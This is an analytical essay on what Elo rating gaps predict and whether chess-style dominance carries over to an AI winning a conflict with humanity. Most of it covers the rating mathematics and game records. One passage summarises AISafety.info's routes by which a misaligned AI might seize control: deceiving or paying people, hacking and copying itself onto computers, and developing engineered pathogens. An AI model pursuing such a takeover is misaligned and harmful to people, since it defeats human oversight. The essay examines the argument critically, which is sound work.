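# What a rating gap says about who wins, and whether it carries over to open-ended conflict

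## The argument from superhuman game play to victory in real conflict

An Elo rating is a numerical estimate of a player's strength at a game, based on results against other rated players. The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The world chess federation, FIDE, followed in 1970, and versions of the system now rank tennis players, football teams and video gamers. The rating gap, which is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, forecasts how the two will fare against each other.

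Some writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence argue from rating gaps, or from the example of an amateur facing a grandmaster, that an AI far more capable than people would win a conflict with humanity. The argument works only if a large gap makes the result of a game nearly certain and a conflict with humanity is enough like a game for that certainty to carry over. Chess provides a great deal of evidence on the first point, but the second is much harder to settle.

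### What a rating measures

After a rated game, the winner gains points and the loser loses some. The number depends on the result expected from their ratings. A favourite who wins gains little, an outsider who wins gains a lot, and a draw moves a few points to the lower-rated player. Someone whose rating is too low will keep scoring better than expected and will climb until rating and results agree. In September 2026, FIDE (2026) reported that the Indian player Deekshitha Modipalli had risen 297 points on a single list, to 2454, after two strong tournaments. This was presumably because the earlier rating was too low, not because Modipalli became that much stronger over two tournaments.

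The rating is calculated only from game results. ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* (2026) grades players' moves through move-by-move analysis, which gives a different number. In November 2026, the Uzbek grandmaster Javokhir Sindarov was rated 2778 by results and 2898 by quality of moves.

The forecast depends only on the difference between two ratings, so the scale has no absolute zero. Adding 1000 points to every player's rating would leave every forecast the same. A player rated 2400 is not twice as strong as one rated 1200, and a player who has never had an opponent has no rating. For the same reason, ratings from two groups that never play each other can't be compared directly. CCRL (2026), a team that tests chess programs by playing them against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its list for fast games and Stockfish 18 at 4103 on its separate list for Fischer Random, a form of chess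 that shuffles the starting places of the pieces. The 311-point gap doesn't measure how much stronger the newer version is, because each list has its own scale.

With that caution, a few figures can serve as rough reference points. The pseudonymous blogger titotal gives figures for an amateur and a master in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists the top human players, led by former world champion Magnus Carlsen, whose rating is his lowest since November 2010.

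| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| titotal, a casual adult player | about 1100 |
| Average club player, as the US federation first set its scale | 1500 |
| Chess master | about 2200 |
| Sindarov, challenger for the world title, November 2026 | 2778 |
| Carlsen, highest-rated human, December 2026 | 2804 |
| Carlsen's peak, the human record | 2882 |
| Stockfish 17.1, on a list of programs only, May 2026 | 3792 |

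At face value, the ratings put Stockfish further above Carlsen (988 points) than Carlsen is above an ordinary master (604). For the older Stockfish 14, titotal uses a lower rating, 3549. The essay *Just how good are modern chess computers* compares Stockfish 17 to Lionel Messi trying to score against an average twelve-year-old, who represents a chess master. In this comparison, a reader who does not play chess is a toddler who cannot yet walk in a straight line.

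The usual formula multiplies the stronger side's odds (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) by ten for every 400 points of rating gap. Using this formula, titotal estimates the chance of beating a master at about 1 in 500, Carlsen (rated 2853) at 1 in 24,000, and Stockfish 14 at 1 in 1.3 million. But titotal calls such estimates crude for very large gaps, and suspects that the real chance of beating Stockfish is even lower and would depend on stumbling on a bug in its code.

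### From the chessboard to a struggle for control

AISafety.info, a project that writes introductions to AI safety, gives the argument in a short article. Suppose an AI has worked out that controlling the world would serve its aims. It might obey people if it is weak, trade with them if its power roughly matches theirs, or try to seize control if it is capable enough. AISafety.info thinks the AI could succeed, because intelligence, which it defines as every trait that goes into making effective decisions, confers a kind of power. People have power over chimpanzees for this reason. Although chimpanzees are physically stronger, people would still beat them even if all the world's chimpanzees banded together and matched humans in number.

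The argument uses chess to answer the objection that nobody can say how the AI would win. Anyone can predict that Carlsen will beat an amateur, even though nobody can say how he will do it. An amateur who could reliably predict Carlsen's moves would be as good as Carlsen.

It is possible to predict the winner of a chess game without predicting the moves because the two predictions draw on different evidence. Predicting the moves requires solving the positions, which takes a grandmaster's skill, while predicting the winner requires only a record of past results, which a rating summarizes. Someone who does not know how a knight moves could look up two players' ratings and bet sensibly. So a critic who asks for the AI's exact plan and gets no answer has not yet shown that the AI would fail.

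Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, drew a stronger conclusion from the same comparison. According to titotal, Miles likened humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details of the fight were not worth discussing because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

Confidence in Carlsen rests on thousands of games against opponents who themselves played thousands more. Humanity has no such record against a superhuman AI, so there is no measured gap to put into the formula. AISafety.info instead bases its confidence partly on the chimpanzee comparison and partly on a condition it states, that the abstract argument matters only where there is "a large and complex space of strategies to search through". Noughts and crosses has no such space, so two careful children will draw every game, and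 being more intelligent would not help either of them win.

AISafety.info replies that the real world is complex enough to give an AI many ways to gain an advantage. An AI could make money in financial markets or through some new scheme, as Bitcoin's anonymous inventor made billions without needing to appear in person. It could pay people to act for it, or use detailed models of their psychology to persuade or deceive them. It could break into computers and copy itself onto them. It could develop weapons, including engineered pathogens, if people it had hired or persuaded gave it access to a laboratory. It could also combine several of these methods, or do something nobody has thought of. AISafety.info concludes that such an AI "may well put together a winning plan". Another version of the article, *AI can win a conflict against us*, makes the slightly stronger claim that it is "pretty clear"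 that a strongly superhuman intelligence could take control.

"Could" and "may well" are weaker than Miles's wording, and much weaker than 1 in 1.3 million. Other writers fall in between. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* starts from the program's lead of more than 800 points over the human record, which the formula converts into odds of roughly 100 to 1 against Carlsen at his peak, and goes on to a "fight for control of the future". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a superintelligence as far above people as people are above ants. Bourgon said it would probably, in principle, give whoever had it a decisive advantage over every other actor, because it could develop technologies that are now hard to imagine. The host compared this to guns against swords. That example fits chess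 rather badly, because a grandmaster wins without better equipment. It does illustrate a second route to victory, in which skill first produces a material lead that then decides the fight.

### What winning would mean

A chess player wins when the opponent is checkmated or resigns. In a conflict over the world, the usual term for victory is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines it as superiority, in technology and in other respects, that would be enough for an AI "to achieve complete world domination". An AI could hold this advantage without using it.

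That last feature makes it hard to tell who has ever had one. KatjaGrace (2014) led an online discussion of the idea in *Superintelligence 7*, where one participant proposed the United States in the first year of the atomic bomb. The participant thought the country could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another doubted this, arguing that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace found the case plausible but remarked that the United States was a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have had far more trouble doing the same.

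The bar for a decisive strategic advantage also changes over time. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the holder may have to be safe from every present and future attack. An AI that wrecked civilisation and was destroyed in the process would have caused a catastrophe without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage. "The AI would win" can therefore mean different things, and evidence that it would win in one sense is not necessarily evidence that it would win in another.

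### The argument in steps

Few of these writers lay the reasoning out formally. In its strong form it goes like this:

1. AI will come to exceed humans by a large gap in the abilities that decide conflicts.
2. Where one side exceeds the other by a large gap, the stronger side is nearly certain to win.
3. A conflict between such an AI and humanity is enough like a game for premise 2 to hold.
4. So such an AI would be nearly certain to win a conflict with humanity.

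The conclusion does not say that a conflict will happen, or that the AI would want one. It says who would win.

Premise 1 can hold even if the AI has weak spots, as long as it is the stronger side overall. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* argues that the program beats all humans even though it does not understand chess better than they do in every situation. But a gap of nearly a thousand points at chess measures only the difference in skill at chess, not at running a war or a bank fraud, for which no rating list exists. If intelligence means whatever makes decisions effective, as in AISafety.info's broad definition, then a much more intelligent AI will be much better at conflict almost by definition. The open question is then whether any given AI is intelligent in that sense.

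Premise 2 holds at least roughly for chess, and it does not seem to be unique to chess. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* describes serious competitors in the video game Dota 2 as so much better than everyone else that they fall outside the ordinary distribution of skill. Competition trains them out of mistakes that an opponent could exploit.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 while world champion, wrote in *Fortune* that chess has strict rules and a clear goal, and so suited a machine that examined 200 million positions a second under rules that people had programmed in (Kasparov, 2017). Business, education and investing, he wrote, have no such tidy framework. However, he was explaining why an older kind of program succeeded, not setting a limit for later ones. The Algorithmic Bridge also contrasts the well-defined rules,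 limited actions and perfect information of chess with the boundlessness of the real world, but observes that AI has since mastered poker and Diplomacy. Machines can therefore win contests quite unlike chess, since poker hides the cards and Diplomacy has seven players who negotiate and betray one another.

People disagree about whether an advantage in intelligence matters more or less as the setting gets more complex. In the comments on titotal's essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, one reader placed chess near noughts and crosses because strong programs mostly draw with each other, so there may be little room to play better than they do. (Across the nearly two million games on CCRL's list for fast chess, between programs of every strength, 45.9% were draws.) The reader thought real life is so far beyond human ability that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably decide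 it. Another reader answered that people act under great uncertainty and that their actions add up smoothly, which makes it very hard to argue anything about life as one general game. Both could be partly right, because a richer set of strategies gives the stronger side more to find, while uncertainty makes that side less sure that what it finds will work.

### What a rated game guarantees

A rated chess game is bounded, with fixed rules, a fixed set of moves, a defined end, and players who have agreed to play. The rating formula assumes all of this, along with several other conditions so familiar that chess players hardly notice them.

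Chess players start with equal forces. White gains a small advantage from moving first (White scored 54.6% on the same CCRL list), but otherwise the players differ only in skill. An AI and humanity would start with very different resources. titotal, who has beaten Stockfish when the program began without its queen, points out that a rogue AI caught early might face all the world's militaries while still depending on people for electricity and servers. A reader objected that no such AI would reveal itself at its weakest moment, and that detecting deceit is also a contest of intelligence. Another reader counted the AI's knowledge of nearly everything people have written as a large resource.

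Chess players can see the whole board, and only their opponent's thoughts are hidden from them. In a real conflict, each side hides its forces and plans, and chance events can disrupt both sides.

Chess players also play one game at a time, and losing a game doesn't reduce what they start the next one with. On 5 December 2026, Sindarov led Gukesh by two points with five games left (ChessBase, *World Championship Game 9*, 2026), but Gukesh will start the tenth game with a full set of pieces. A side that loses a battle has fewer soldiers, less money or less territory for the next one, and after some losses it cannot fight again.

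The rules of chess stay fixed throughout a game. In a conflict, either side may invent a weapon, bribe an official or cut a power cable, and no arbiter will disallow it.

The analogy with games assumes exactly two players, but humanity is not a single player with one plan, and there may be more than one AI. *AI can win a conflict against us* sets aside, in a footnote, the case of several powerful misaligned AIs, which might keep one another in check, to humanity's benefit, or team up against it. titotal raises the possibility that people could defeat a more intelligent rogue AI with the help of a less intelligent one they can control.

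Finally, both players in a game have agreed to play until it ends. Parties to a conflict can hide, bargain, surrender or refuse to engage. AISafety.info's own account begins with AIs that obey or trade because they are too weak to do better by fighting.

Each of these six conditions affects the chance of winning differently when it fails, and the failures need not all favour the same side.

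## How a rating gap becomes an expected score

A rated chess game meets all six conditions, and a short formula turns the rating gap into an expected score, which is the average number of points per game when a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. The formula follows from a single assumption about how strength carries over from one opponent to the next. Claims about very large gaps depend heavily on that assumption. Players a thousand rating points apart rarely meet, so the chance of an upset between them is usually estimated from games between players with much closer ratings.

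### Odds that multiply

Leaving draws aside for now, suppose A beats B at odds of 10 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds. Odds are assumed to multiply along the chain, so A beats C at 100 to 1. *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978) takes this rule from a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

The rest is algebra. A's rating gap over C is A's gap over B plus B's gap over C. If gaps add while odds multiply, then every extra point of gap must multiply the odds by the same factor. The chess scale sets that factor at ten for every 400 points, so for a rating gap D:

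odds = 10^(D/400)

With no draws, the chance of winning is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which gives:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This is the logistic model.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) retells Thomas Jech's argument for why odds should multiply. Someone who has never seen A play C can compare each of them with B. If A beats B and B beats C, that counts for A. If both results go the other way, that counts for C. Any other combination counts for neither. If A is a 10 to 1 favourite over B, and B is a 10 to 1 favourite over C, then A comes out ahead in 100 cases out of 121 and C in only 1, which makes the odds 100 to 1. Jech thought this the only correct way to compare players who have not met, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find a little bold. The rule is sensible for indirect comparison, but A and C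 may not produce those results when they play each other.

The assumption that odds multiply is also stronger than transitivity. In a transitive game, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Multiplying the odds determines exactly how often A beats C. As Hamilton and colleagues point out, it also implies that the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is exactly as likely as the same cycle in reverse. A player whose style troubles one particular opponent is enough to break the assumption.

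The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928, in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and statisticians now call it the Bradley–Terry model. In their version, every player has a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. It works like a raffle in which a player rated 2800 holds ten tickets and a player rated 2400 holds one. Contest success functions, which economists use to turn two sides' efforts or forces into chances of winning, often have the same form. *ArtifactArena* (2026) uses the formula to rate objects that AI models have designed, with the same scale of 400 points for 10-to-1 odds.

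The 400 is a convention. American players already sorted themselves into classes 200 points wide, and under the bell curve that Elo first used, a player one class higher had odds of about 3.17 to 1. The square root of ten is 3.16. Letting 200 points stand for the square root of ten, and so 400 points for ten, made the logistic model agree almost perfectly with the ratings people already had. A set of lecture notes, University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), suggests a simpler motive: Elo wanted one class to be worth about 75% and rounded. (The formula gives 76%.)

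| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger side, without draws | Stronger side's expected score | Weaker side's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.640 | 0.360 |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 600 | 32 to 1 | 0.969 | 0.031 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.0010 |

When the rating gap grows from 800 to 1,200 points, the stronger side's expected score rises by less than one percentage point, but the weaker side's falls by a factor of ten. The last column is therefore more useful for anyone interested in upsets.

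Not every game produces rating gaps as large as those in the bottom rows. According to the University at Buffalo notes, ratings in American professional football run from about 1300 to a little over 1700, so the best team is roughly a 10-to-1 favourite over the worst. Chess ratings run from about 600 for an adult beginner to 2800 for the best players, and the formula gives the best players odds of about 300,000 to 1 against such a beginner.

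### From results back to ratings

The formula also works in reverse. If E is the stronger side's expected score, then:

rating gap = 400 × log10( E / (1 − E) )

A player who scores 75% against an opponent is performing about 191 points better. In the University at Buffalo notes, this figure sets an upper limit on chess ratings. If the program Stockfish 17 could score at least 25% against perfect play, then no player could be rated more than about 200 points above it. Nobody has measured that 25%, because there is no perfect player to test it against. Still, the reasoning holds for any game in which a good enough player can sometimes avoid losing to the best possible play.

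The inverse formula breaks down at a score of 100%, because it divides by zero. In its current regulations, FIDE (2023) calls the gap for a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and enters a notional 800. The same problem affects whole groups of players. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite ratings: however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. If programs won every game against people, we could tell from those games that the gap was large, but not how large. Even a near-perfect record is weak evidence of the gap's size. In a hundred games, a player 800 points behind should score about one point and a player 1,200 points behind about a tenth of a point, and luck can easily hide the difference.

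After each game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by K. FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for those who have reached 2400. With K at 10, a player rated 400 points above the opponent gains 0.9 points for a win, and loses 4.1 for a draw and 9.1 for a defeat. Cortez and Tossounian (2026), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, prove that if skills stay constant and results follow the assumed curve, ratings settle into a stable distribution, which concentrates around the true skills as K shrinks.

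### Good days and bad days

Elo started from a different assumption, that each player's performance in a game is a random draw from a range around their usual level, and the better draw wins. In this model, a weaker player wins by having a good day or because the opponent has a bad one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had modelled comparisons this way in 1927.

A formula requires choosing how a player's performances are distributed across this range. Elo admitted that nobody can objectively measure a performance in a single game, so the choice is partly a guess that only results can check. He assumed a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 200 points for every player. The difference between two performances then has a standard deviation of 200 times the square root of two, about 283 points. A gap of 400 points is 1.41 standard deviations, which corresponds to an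 expected score of 92%.

A different distribution, the Gumbel, yields the logistic curve exactly, as Berg (2020) shows in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. It is lopsided, with a long tail on the side of unusually good performances. For a player whose most likely performance is 2500, 95% of performances fall between 2229 and 3049, a range that extends about twice as far above 2500 as below it. Berg calls the model restrictive because it gives every player the same spread, when stronger players may well be more consistent.

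Hamilton and colleagues trace the reasoning behind each shape to work from 1967 on how people compare sensations. A sensation that is the average of many small stimuli follows the normal distribution, while one that is the strongest of them commonly follows the Gumbel. In chess, a performance that reflected the average quality of a player's moves would be roughly normal, and one that depended on the player's single best idea would be closer to Gumbel. The difference between two Gumbel performances follows the logistic curve. The same curve results if performance depends on a player's worst move, as it might in amateur games, because reversing both Gumbel distributions leaves the distribution of the differences unchanged.

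Statisticians have another reason to prefer the logistic curve. Szczecinski (2026) shows in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* that, in games without draws, it is the only curve for which Elo's update rule is also a step towards the ratings that make the observed results most probable. This makes the curve convenient, but it isn't evidence that chess results follow it.

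### How near is near-certain?

For most purposes the choice of curve makes no difference. At a 400-point gap, the normal curve gives the stronger side an expected score of 92% and the logistic curve gives 91%. Without draws, it would take about 2,000 games to tell the two curves apart at that gap, though they are easier to distinguish at larger ones.

| Rating gap | Weaker side's expected score, logistic curve | Weaker side's expected score, normal curve |
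|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 4.2 | 1 in 4.2 |
| 400 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 13 |
| 600 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 59 |
| 800 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 428 |
| 1,200 | 1 in 1,001 | about 1 in 90,000 |

On the logistic curve, each 400 points multiplies the favourite's odds by ten, however large the gap already is. On the normal curve, which Elo originally assumed, the first 400 points multiply the odds by about 12, the next 400 by 36, and the next 400 by more than 200. Odds on the normal curve therefore can't be multiplied along a chain of players. If A is rated 400 points above B, and B is 400 above C, multiplying the odds would make A a 137-to-1 favourite over C, but the normal curve gives 427 to 1.

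At a gap of 1,200 points, both curves make the stronger side nearly certain to win, which is enough for a bet on one game. But the weaker side's chance of an upset is about ninety times as high on the logistic curve as on the normal curve. Over 10,000 games, the logistic curve gives the weaker players about ten points in total and the normal curve about a tenth of a point, so finding out which is right would take thousands of games between players that far apart.

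Official ratings provide almost no test of this, because they hardly use the far end of the curve. FIDE still uses a table based on the normal curve, with expected scores given to two decimal places, so a gap of more than 735 points counts as an expected score of 1.00. For players rated below 2650, it treats any gap above 400 as 400. An older FIDE handbook page, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the logistic formula as a close approximation to the tables, which is true over the range where the expected scores in the tables still vary with the gap.

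Elo had doubts about the normal curve's thin tail. He noted that in long series of measurements, large deviations occur more often than the normal distribution predicts, and he thought the logistic family was better suited to performances gathered from tournaments of different lengths. I take this as a reason to expect more upsets than the normal curve predicts, but it doesn't establish that the odds keep growing by a factor of exactly ten for every 400 points. Checking how well either curve matches real results requires game records.

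Forecasts should also be cautious even if the logistic model is exactly true, because ratings are estimates, and errors in them make favourites look stronger than they are. A player with a high rating has probably been somewhat lucky as well as good. Szczecinski simulated 30 players whose results obeyed the logistic model and then forecast their games from their ratings. The forecasts worked best with the 400 in the formula replaced by about 450 when K was 20, and by about 580 when K was 60. With those changes, the forecast odds for a nominal 10-to-1 favourite fall to roughly 8-to-1 when K is 20 and 5-to-1 when K is 60.

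### Expected score and win probability

Chess has draws, so an expected score is not in general a chance of winning. The two are linked by an identity:

expected score = chance of a win + half the chance of a draw

An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91% wins and 9% losses, or 82% wins, 18% draws and no losses. With a rating gap of 400, the stronger player is expected to score ten times as many game points as the weaker one, but the gap doesn't determine whether the weaker player ever wins a game.

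Draws are too common to ignore. Berg found that in about 2.1 million tournament games between players rated 2000 or more, evenly matched opponents drew 35% to 55% of the time, with stronger players drawing more often. Evenly matched programs drew 46% to 84% of the time. According to Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026), top players draw so often that their ratings barely move, which led the statistician Mark Glickman to devise a new way to rate them.

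Berg also fitted a formula for the chance of a draw, which depends on White's rating and the gap. For a 2400-rated player with White against a 2000-rated opponent, it gives about 14%. Combined with an expected score of 0.91, that means 84% wins, 14% draws and 2% losses. The weaker player gets 9% of the points, mostly from draws.

Elo's system counts a draw as half a point without specifying how often draws should happen. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) worked backwards to find a draw rate that would make the method statistically exact, and Szczecinski derives the same kind of rule for games with any number of evenly spaced outcomes. For chess, it is as if every game consisted of two hidden half-games without draws, each of which the stronger player wins with probability E. Winning both wins the game, and winning one draws it:

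- win: E²
- draw: 2E(1 − E)
- loss: (1 − E)²

For a 400-point rating gap, this rule gives the favourite 83% wins, 17% draws and 0.8% losses. The favourite wins a hundred games for each one lost, though it still scores only ten times as many points as its opponent. Between equal players the rule gives 50% draws, which is about right for grandmasters and too low for the best programs. Szczecinski warns that nothing guarantees this rule is the best description of real games.

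A draw is worth half a point under the rules of chess, but a side that only needed to avoid defeat would count it as a success. At a gap of 400 points, the lower-rated side's chance of success by that standard could be anywhere from 9% to 18%.

### An amateur against Stockfish

The 1-in-1.3-million figure that titotal gives for an amateur beating Stockfish 14 follows from their ratings. The amateur is rated about 1100 and the program 3549, a gap of 2,449 points. Dividing the gap by 400 gives 6.12, and ten to the power 6.12 is about 1.3 million. Adding one and taking the reciprocal gives the amateur's expected score, about 0.00000075 points per game.

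The same number comes from a chain of imaginary opponents rated 1500, 1900, 2300, 2700, 3100 and 3500. Each is a 10-to-1 favourite over the one before, and the first is a 10-to-1 favourite over the amateur. The six steps multiply to odds of a million to one, and the last 49 points raise those odds by about a third. Games between players at the lower end of this chain are common. The step from 2700 to 3100 is less certain because it goes from grandmasters to programs, and a list that rates programs only against one another can't measure it.

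The figure of 1 in 1.3 million is the amateur's expected score, a share of the points in which a draw counts as half a point. If the amateur never won but occasionally drew, that score would mean one draw in about 660,000 games. Under the half-game rule, the rate of draws is almost exactly that, and the chance of an outright win is about 1 in 1.8 trillion. Under Elo's normal curve, the expected score is far smaller, about 1 in 420 quadrillion.

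These figures describe the same two players with the same two ratings, and no match could show which figure is right. Even 1.3 million games, at an hour each and played day and night, would take about 150 years. None of the curves accounts for the bug that titotal had in mind.

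## Where the formula's predictions fail

Nobody can play enough games to test a forecast of one upset in 1.3 million, but the world chess federation has records of millions of games at smaller gaps. They show that human favourites score less than their ratings predict. Larger gaps usually have to be estimated through intermediate opponents, and the formula's predictions can then be badly wrong. This happened with Go programs that were far stronger than any human but still lost to opponents that amateurs could beat.

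### What the game records show

In *The Elo rating system* (2011), the statistician Jeff Sonas compared the expected scores in FIDE's table with the results of 1.54 million games, nearly all those FIDE rated between October 2007 and August 2010. In the 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, the favourites scored 88.2%, below the table's 92%. Favourites 240 points ahead scored about 76%, which the table gives for a gap of 200. Throughout the data, favourites scored about what the table gives for a gap five sixths as large.

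Shrinking a rating gap by a sixth raises the odds to the power of five sixths, which changes a forecast little at 200 points but a lot at 2,000. The 2,449-point gap between titotal, an amateur, and Stockfish 14 would shrink to 2,041, and titotal's expected score would rise from 1 in 1.3 million to about 1 in 127,000. This assumes that gaps shrink by the same proportion all the way up the scale, which nobody has checked.

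The gaps may have been too wide because of errors in the ratings, which had this effect in Szczecinski's simulations. A reader of Sonas's article suggested another cause, FIDE's 400-point cap. Under the cap, no favourite had an expected score above 92%, so strong players who beat much weaker ones gained points they had not earned. This may have stretched the scale at the top. Either way, the fault would lie in the ratings and not in the shape of the curve. Sonas found that the curve fitted well once he multiplied the gaps by five sixths and removed the cap.

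The records could in principle also settle whether results follow the logistic curve or Elo's original normal curve. This table applies the five-sixths correction to both:

| Rating gap | Games | Favourites' actual score | Logistic curve, corrected | Normal curve, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 4,642 | about 70% | 70.3% | 70.2% |
| 240 | 3,180 | about 76% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 400 | 836 | 88.2% | 87.2% | 88.1% |
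| 700 | 53 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 98.0% |

The normal curve looks better in the last two rows, but the evidence is thin. In the 53 games with a 700-point rating gap, the favourites dropped one point in total, while the logistic curve predicts 1.8. Sonas also grouped the games into wider bands and found that favourites rated 700 to 900 points higher typically scored 98% to 100%, which again leans towards the normal curve. He saw no sign of scores levelling off below 98%, but he did see some evidence that even an 800-point favourite should not expect to score more than 99%.

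Berg found the same advantage for human underdogs in a different set of games. In Berg's fitted model, a 2400-rated player with White against Carlsen, then rated 2872, should perform like a player rated 2573, which makes the effective gap about 300 points instead of 472. Having White accounts for about 35 points of that reduction. Berg warns that the model may be less accurate for a rating as extreme as Carlsen's.

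Among chess programs, favourites score higher than the formula predicts. Berg analysed nearly 100,000 games between programs rated above 2900. In the fitted model, a program rated 3400 playing White against one rated 3200 performs as if its rating were 119 points higher, with about 39 of those points coming from moving first. Berg doesn't explain why the pattern is the reverse of the one among people. The strength of a given version of a program doesn't change, so its rating may contain less error than a person's. That could explain why underdogs lose their advantage among programs, but not why favourites gain one. A 100-point gap between programs seems to favour the stronger side more than the same gap between people.

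### Two changes to the official ratings

FIDE has since changed both the ratings and the cap. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) describes how ratings in the lower half of the scale had been deflating month by month. Milvang's adjustment for older games implies that a 400-point gap between two players below 2000 reflected a true gap of about 310 points in January 2008 and only about 230 by April 2023.

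On 1 March 2024, following a proposal by Sonas, FIDE raised every rating between 1000 and 2000 by this rule:

new rating = 0.6 × old rating + 800

A player rated 1000 went up to 1400 and a player rated 1500 to 1700, while a player rated 2000 stayed at 2000. For two players rated between 1000 and 2000, a gap of 400 points became 240, and the odds fell from 10 to 1 to about 4 to 1. The gap between a 2600-rated grandmaster and a 1500-rated amateur fell from 1,100 points to 900, which cut the grandmaster's odds under the logistic model from about 560 to 1 to about 180 to 1. The players' strength had not changed, but the old forecasts had overstated the stronger player's odds in such pairs.

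The second change came in October 2025, when FIDE removed the 400-point cap for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 grandmasters. Under the cap, such a player gained at least 0.8 points for any win, however weak the opponent. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) recounts that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had just gained nine points from 11 wins in local tournaments, some against players rated as low as 1800. Without the cap, a favourite more than 735 points ahead is expected to score 100%, so the favourite gains nothing for a win and loses five points for a draw.

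An expected score of 92% is too low for gaps this large, and 100% is too high. Sonas gave Friedel figures for 199 games from January 2022 to April 2023 between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 192 points, or 96.5%. The logistic model predicts that score for a gap of about 575 points, but every gap in these games exceeded 600. At that rate, a grandmaster would typically score 12.5 in 13 such games, gaining about five rating points under the old rule and losing about five under the new one. Sonas thinks a cap of 500 or 600 points would probably have matched actual results better.

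These 199 games suggest a higher rate of upsets than the wider bands in Sonas's earlier data do, so it is still unclear which curve is right. They were also played before the 2024 correction, when many players rated below 2000 were stronger than their ratings indicated. The correction would have raised an opponent rated 1800 to 1880.

### Gaps measured through other players

Direct games are too rare and too one-sided to measure the largest gaps, so those estimates come from chains of intermediate players.

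Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used such a chain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* to estimate how far KataGo, the strongest freely available program for the board game Go, stood above the best human players. They started with ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. They assumed it would beat the world's top player at least 90% of the time, so they rated it 400 points higher. They then added 150 points for a later version of ELF OpenGo, judged an early KataGo to be about equal to that version, and used games between versions of KataGo to rate the newest one. With a modest amount of search, the newest KataGo was rated at about 4500, more than 600 points above the top human.

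The first link is weak, as they acknowledge. A record of 20 wins and no losses is compatible with a true win rate of only 83%, which would mean a lead of 277 points rather than 400. That error carries into every rating further along the chain.

They also estimated the strength of a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that had never played KataGo or any human. Using a weaker program called Pachi as an intermediary gave a rating of 3813, close to the world's best player at the time. Using Pachi with ten times as much search gave 3419, roughly a top-100 player, and using the program GnuGo gave 3174, roughly a top-300 player. The highest and lowest estimates differ by 639 points, a factor of 40 in the odds of winning.

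Random errors in a chain partly cancel, but errors in the same direction add up. If each of six 400-point links is really worth 333 points, as Sonas's correction suggests for human players, the total is about 400 points too high.

Joining a list of humans to a list of programs is harder still. Sonas raised the problem in 2003 about a Swedish list that ranked chess programs from 90,000 games, all between computers. Games against people could connect such a list to the human scale, but they have become less informative because programs now win almost all of them. If a point is also worth more on one list than on the other, as Berg's results suggest, matching the two lists at one level will not make them agree at others. The 988-point gap between Stockfish 17.1 and Carlsen could therefore be wrong by hundreds of points in either direction.

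### Draws and perfect play limit the scale

In some games, very large rating gaps aren't possible at the top. A chess program that drew half its games against a perfect player and lost the rest would come within the 200-point limit in the University at Buffalo notes. If it drew 84%, the highest rate Berg found between evenly rated programs, a perfect player would be rated only 56 points above it, and no future program could be rated further ahead than that.

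In the board game Hex, perfect play on small boards is known, so its rating can be measured. Two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and set the rating of perfect play to zero, so every weaker player had a negative rating. Over the middle of the range, training with ten times as much computing power added about 500 points, and a network trained with twice as much as its opponent won about two thirds of their games. Once a network reached zero, more computing power did not raise its rating. Although Hex has no draws, two perfect players who take turns going first each win half their games.

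The rating gap between random and perfect play grew with board size, by about 500 points per step according to Jones, although the fitted parameters imply about 270. On either figure, a larger game leaves room for larger differences in skill. This supports AISafety.info's point that intelligence matters most where there are many strategies to search. But we can't infer from it how close people already are to the best possible play in a war or a financial market, which would limit an AI's advantage over them.

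### When the odds do not multiply

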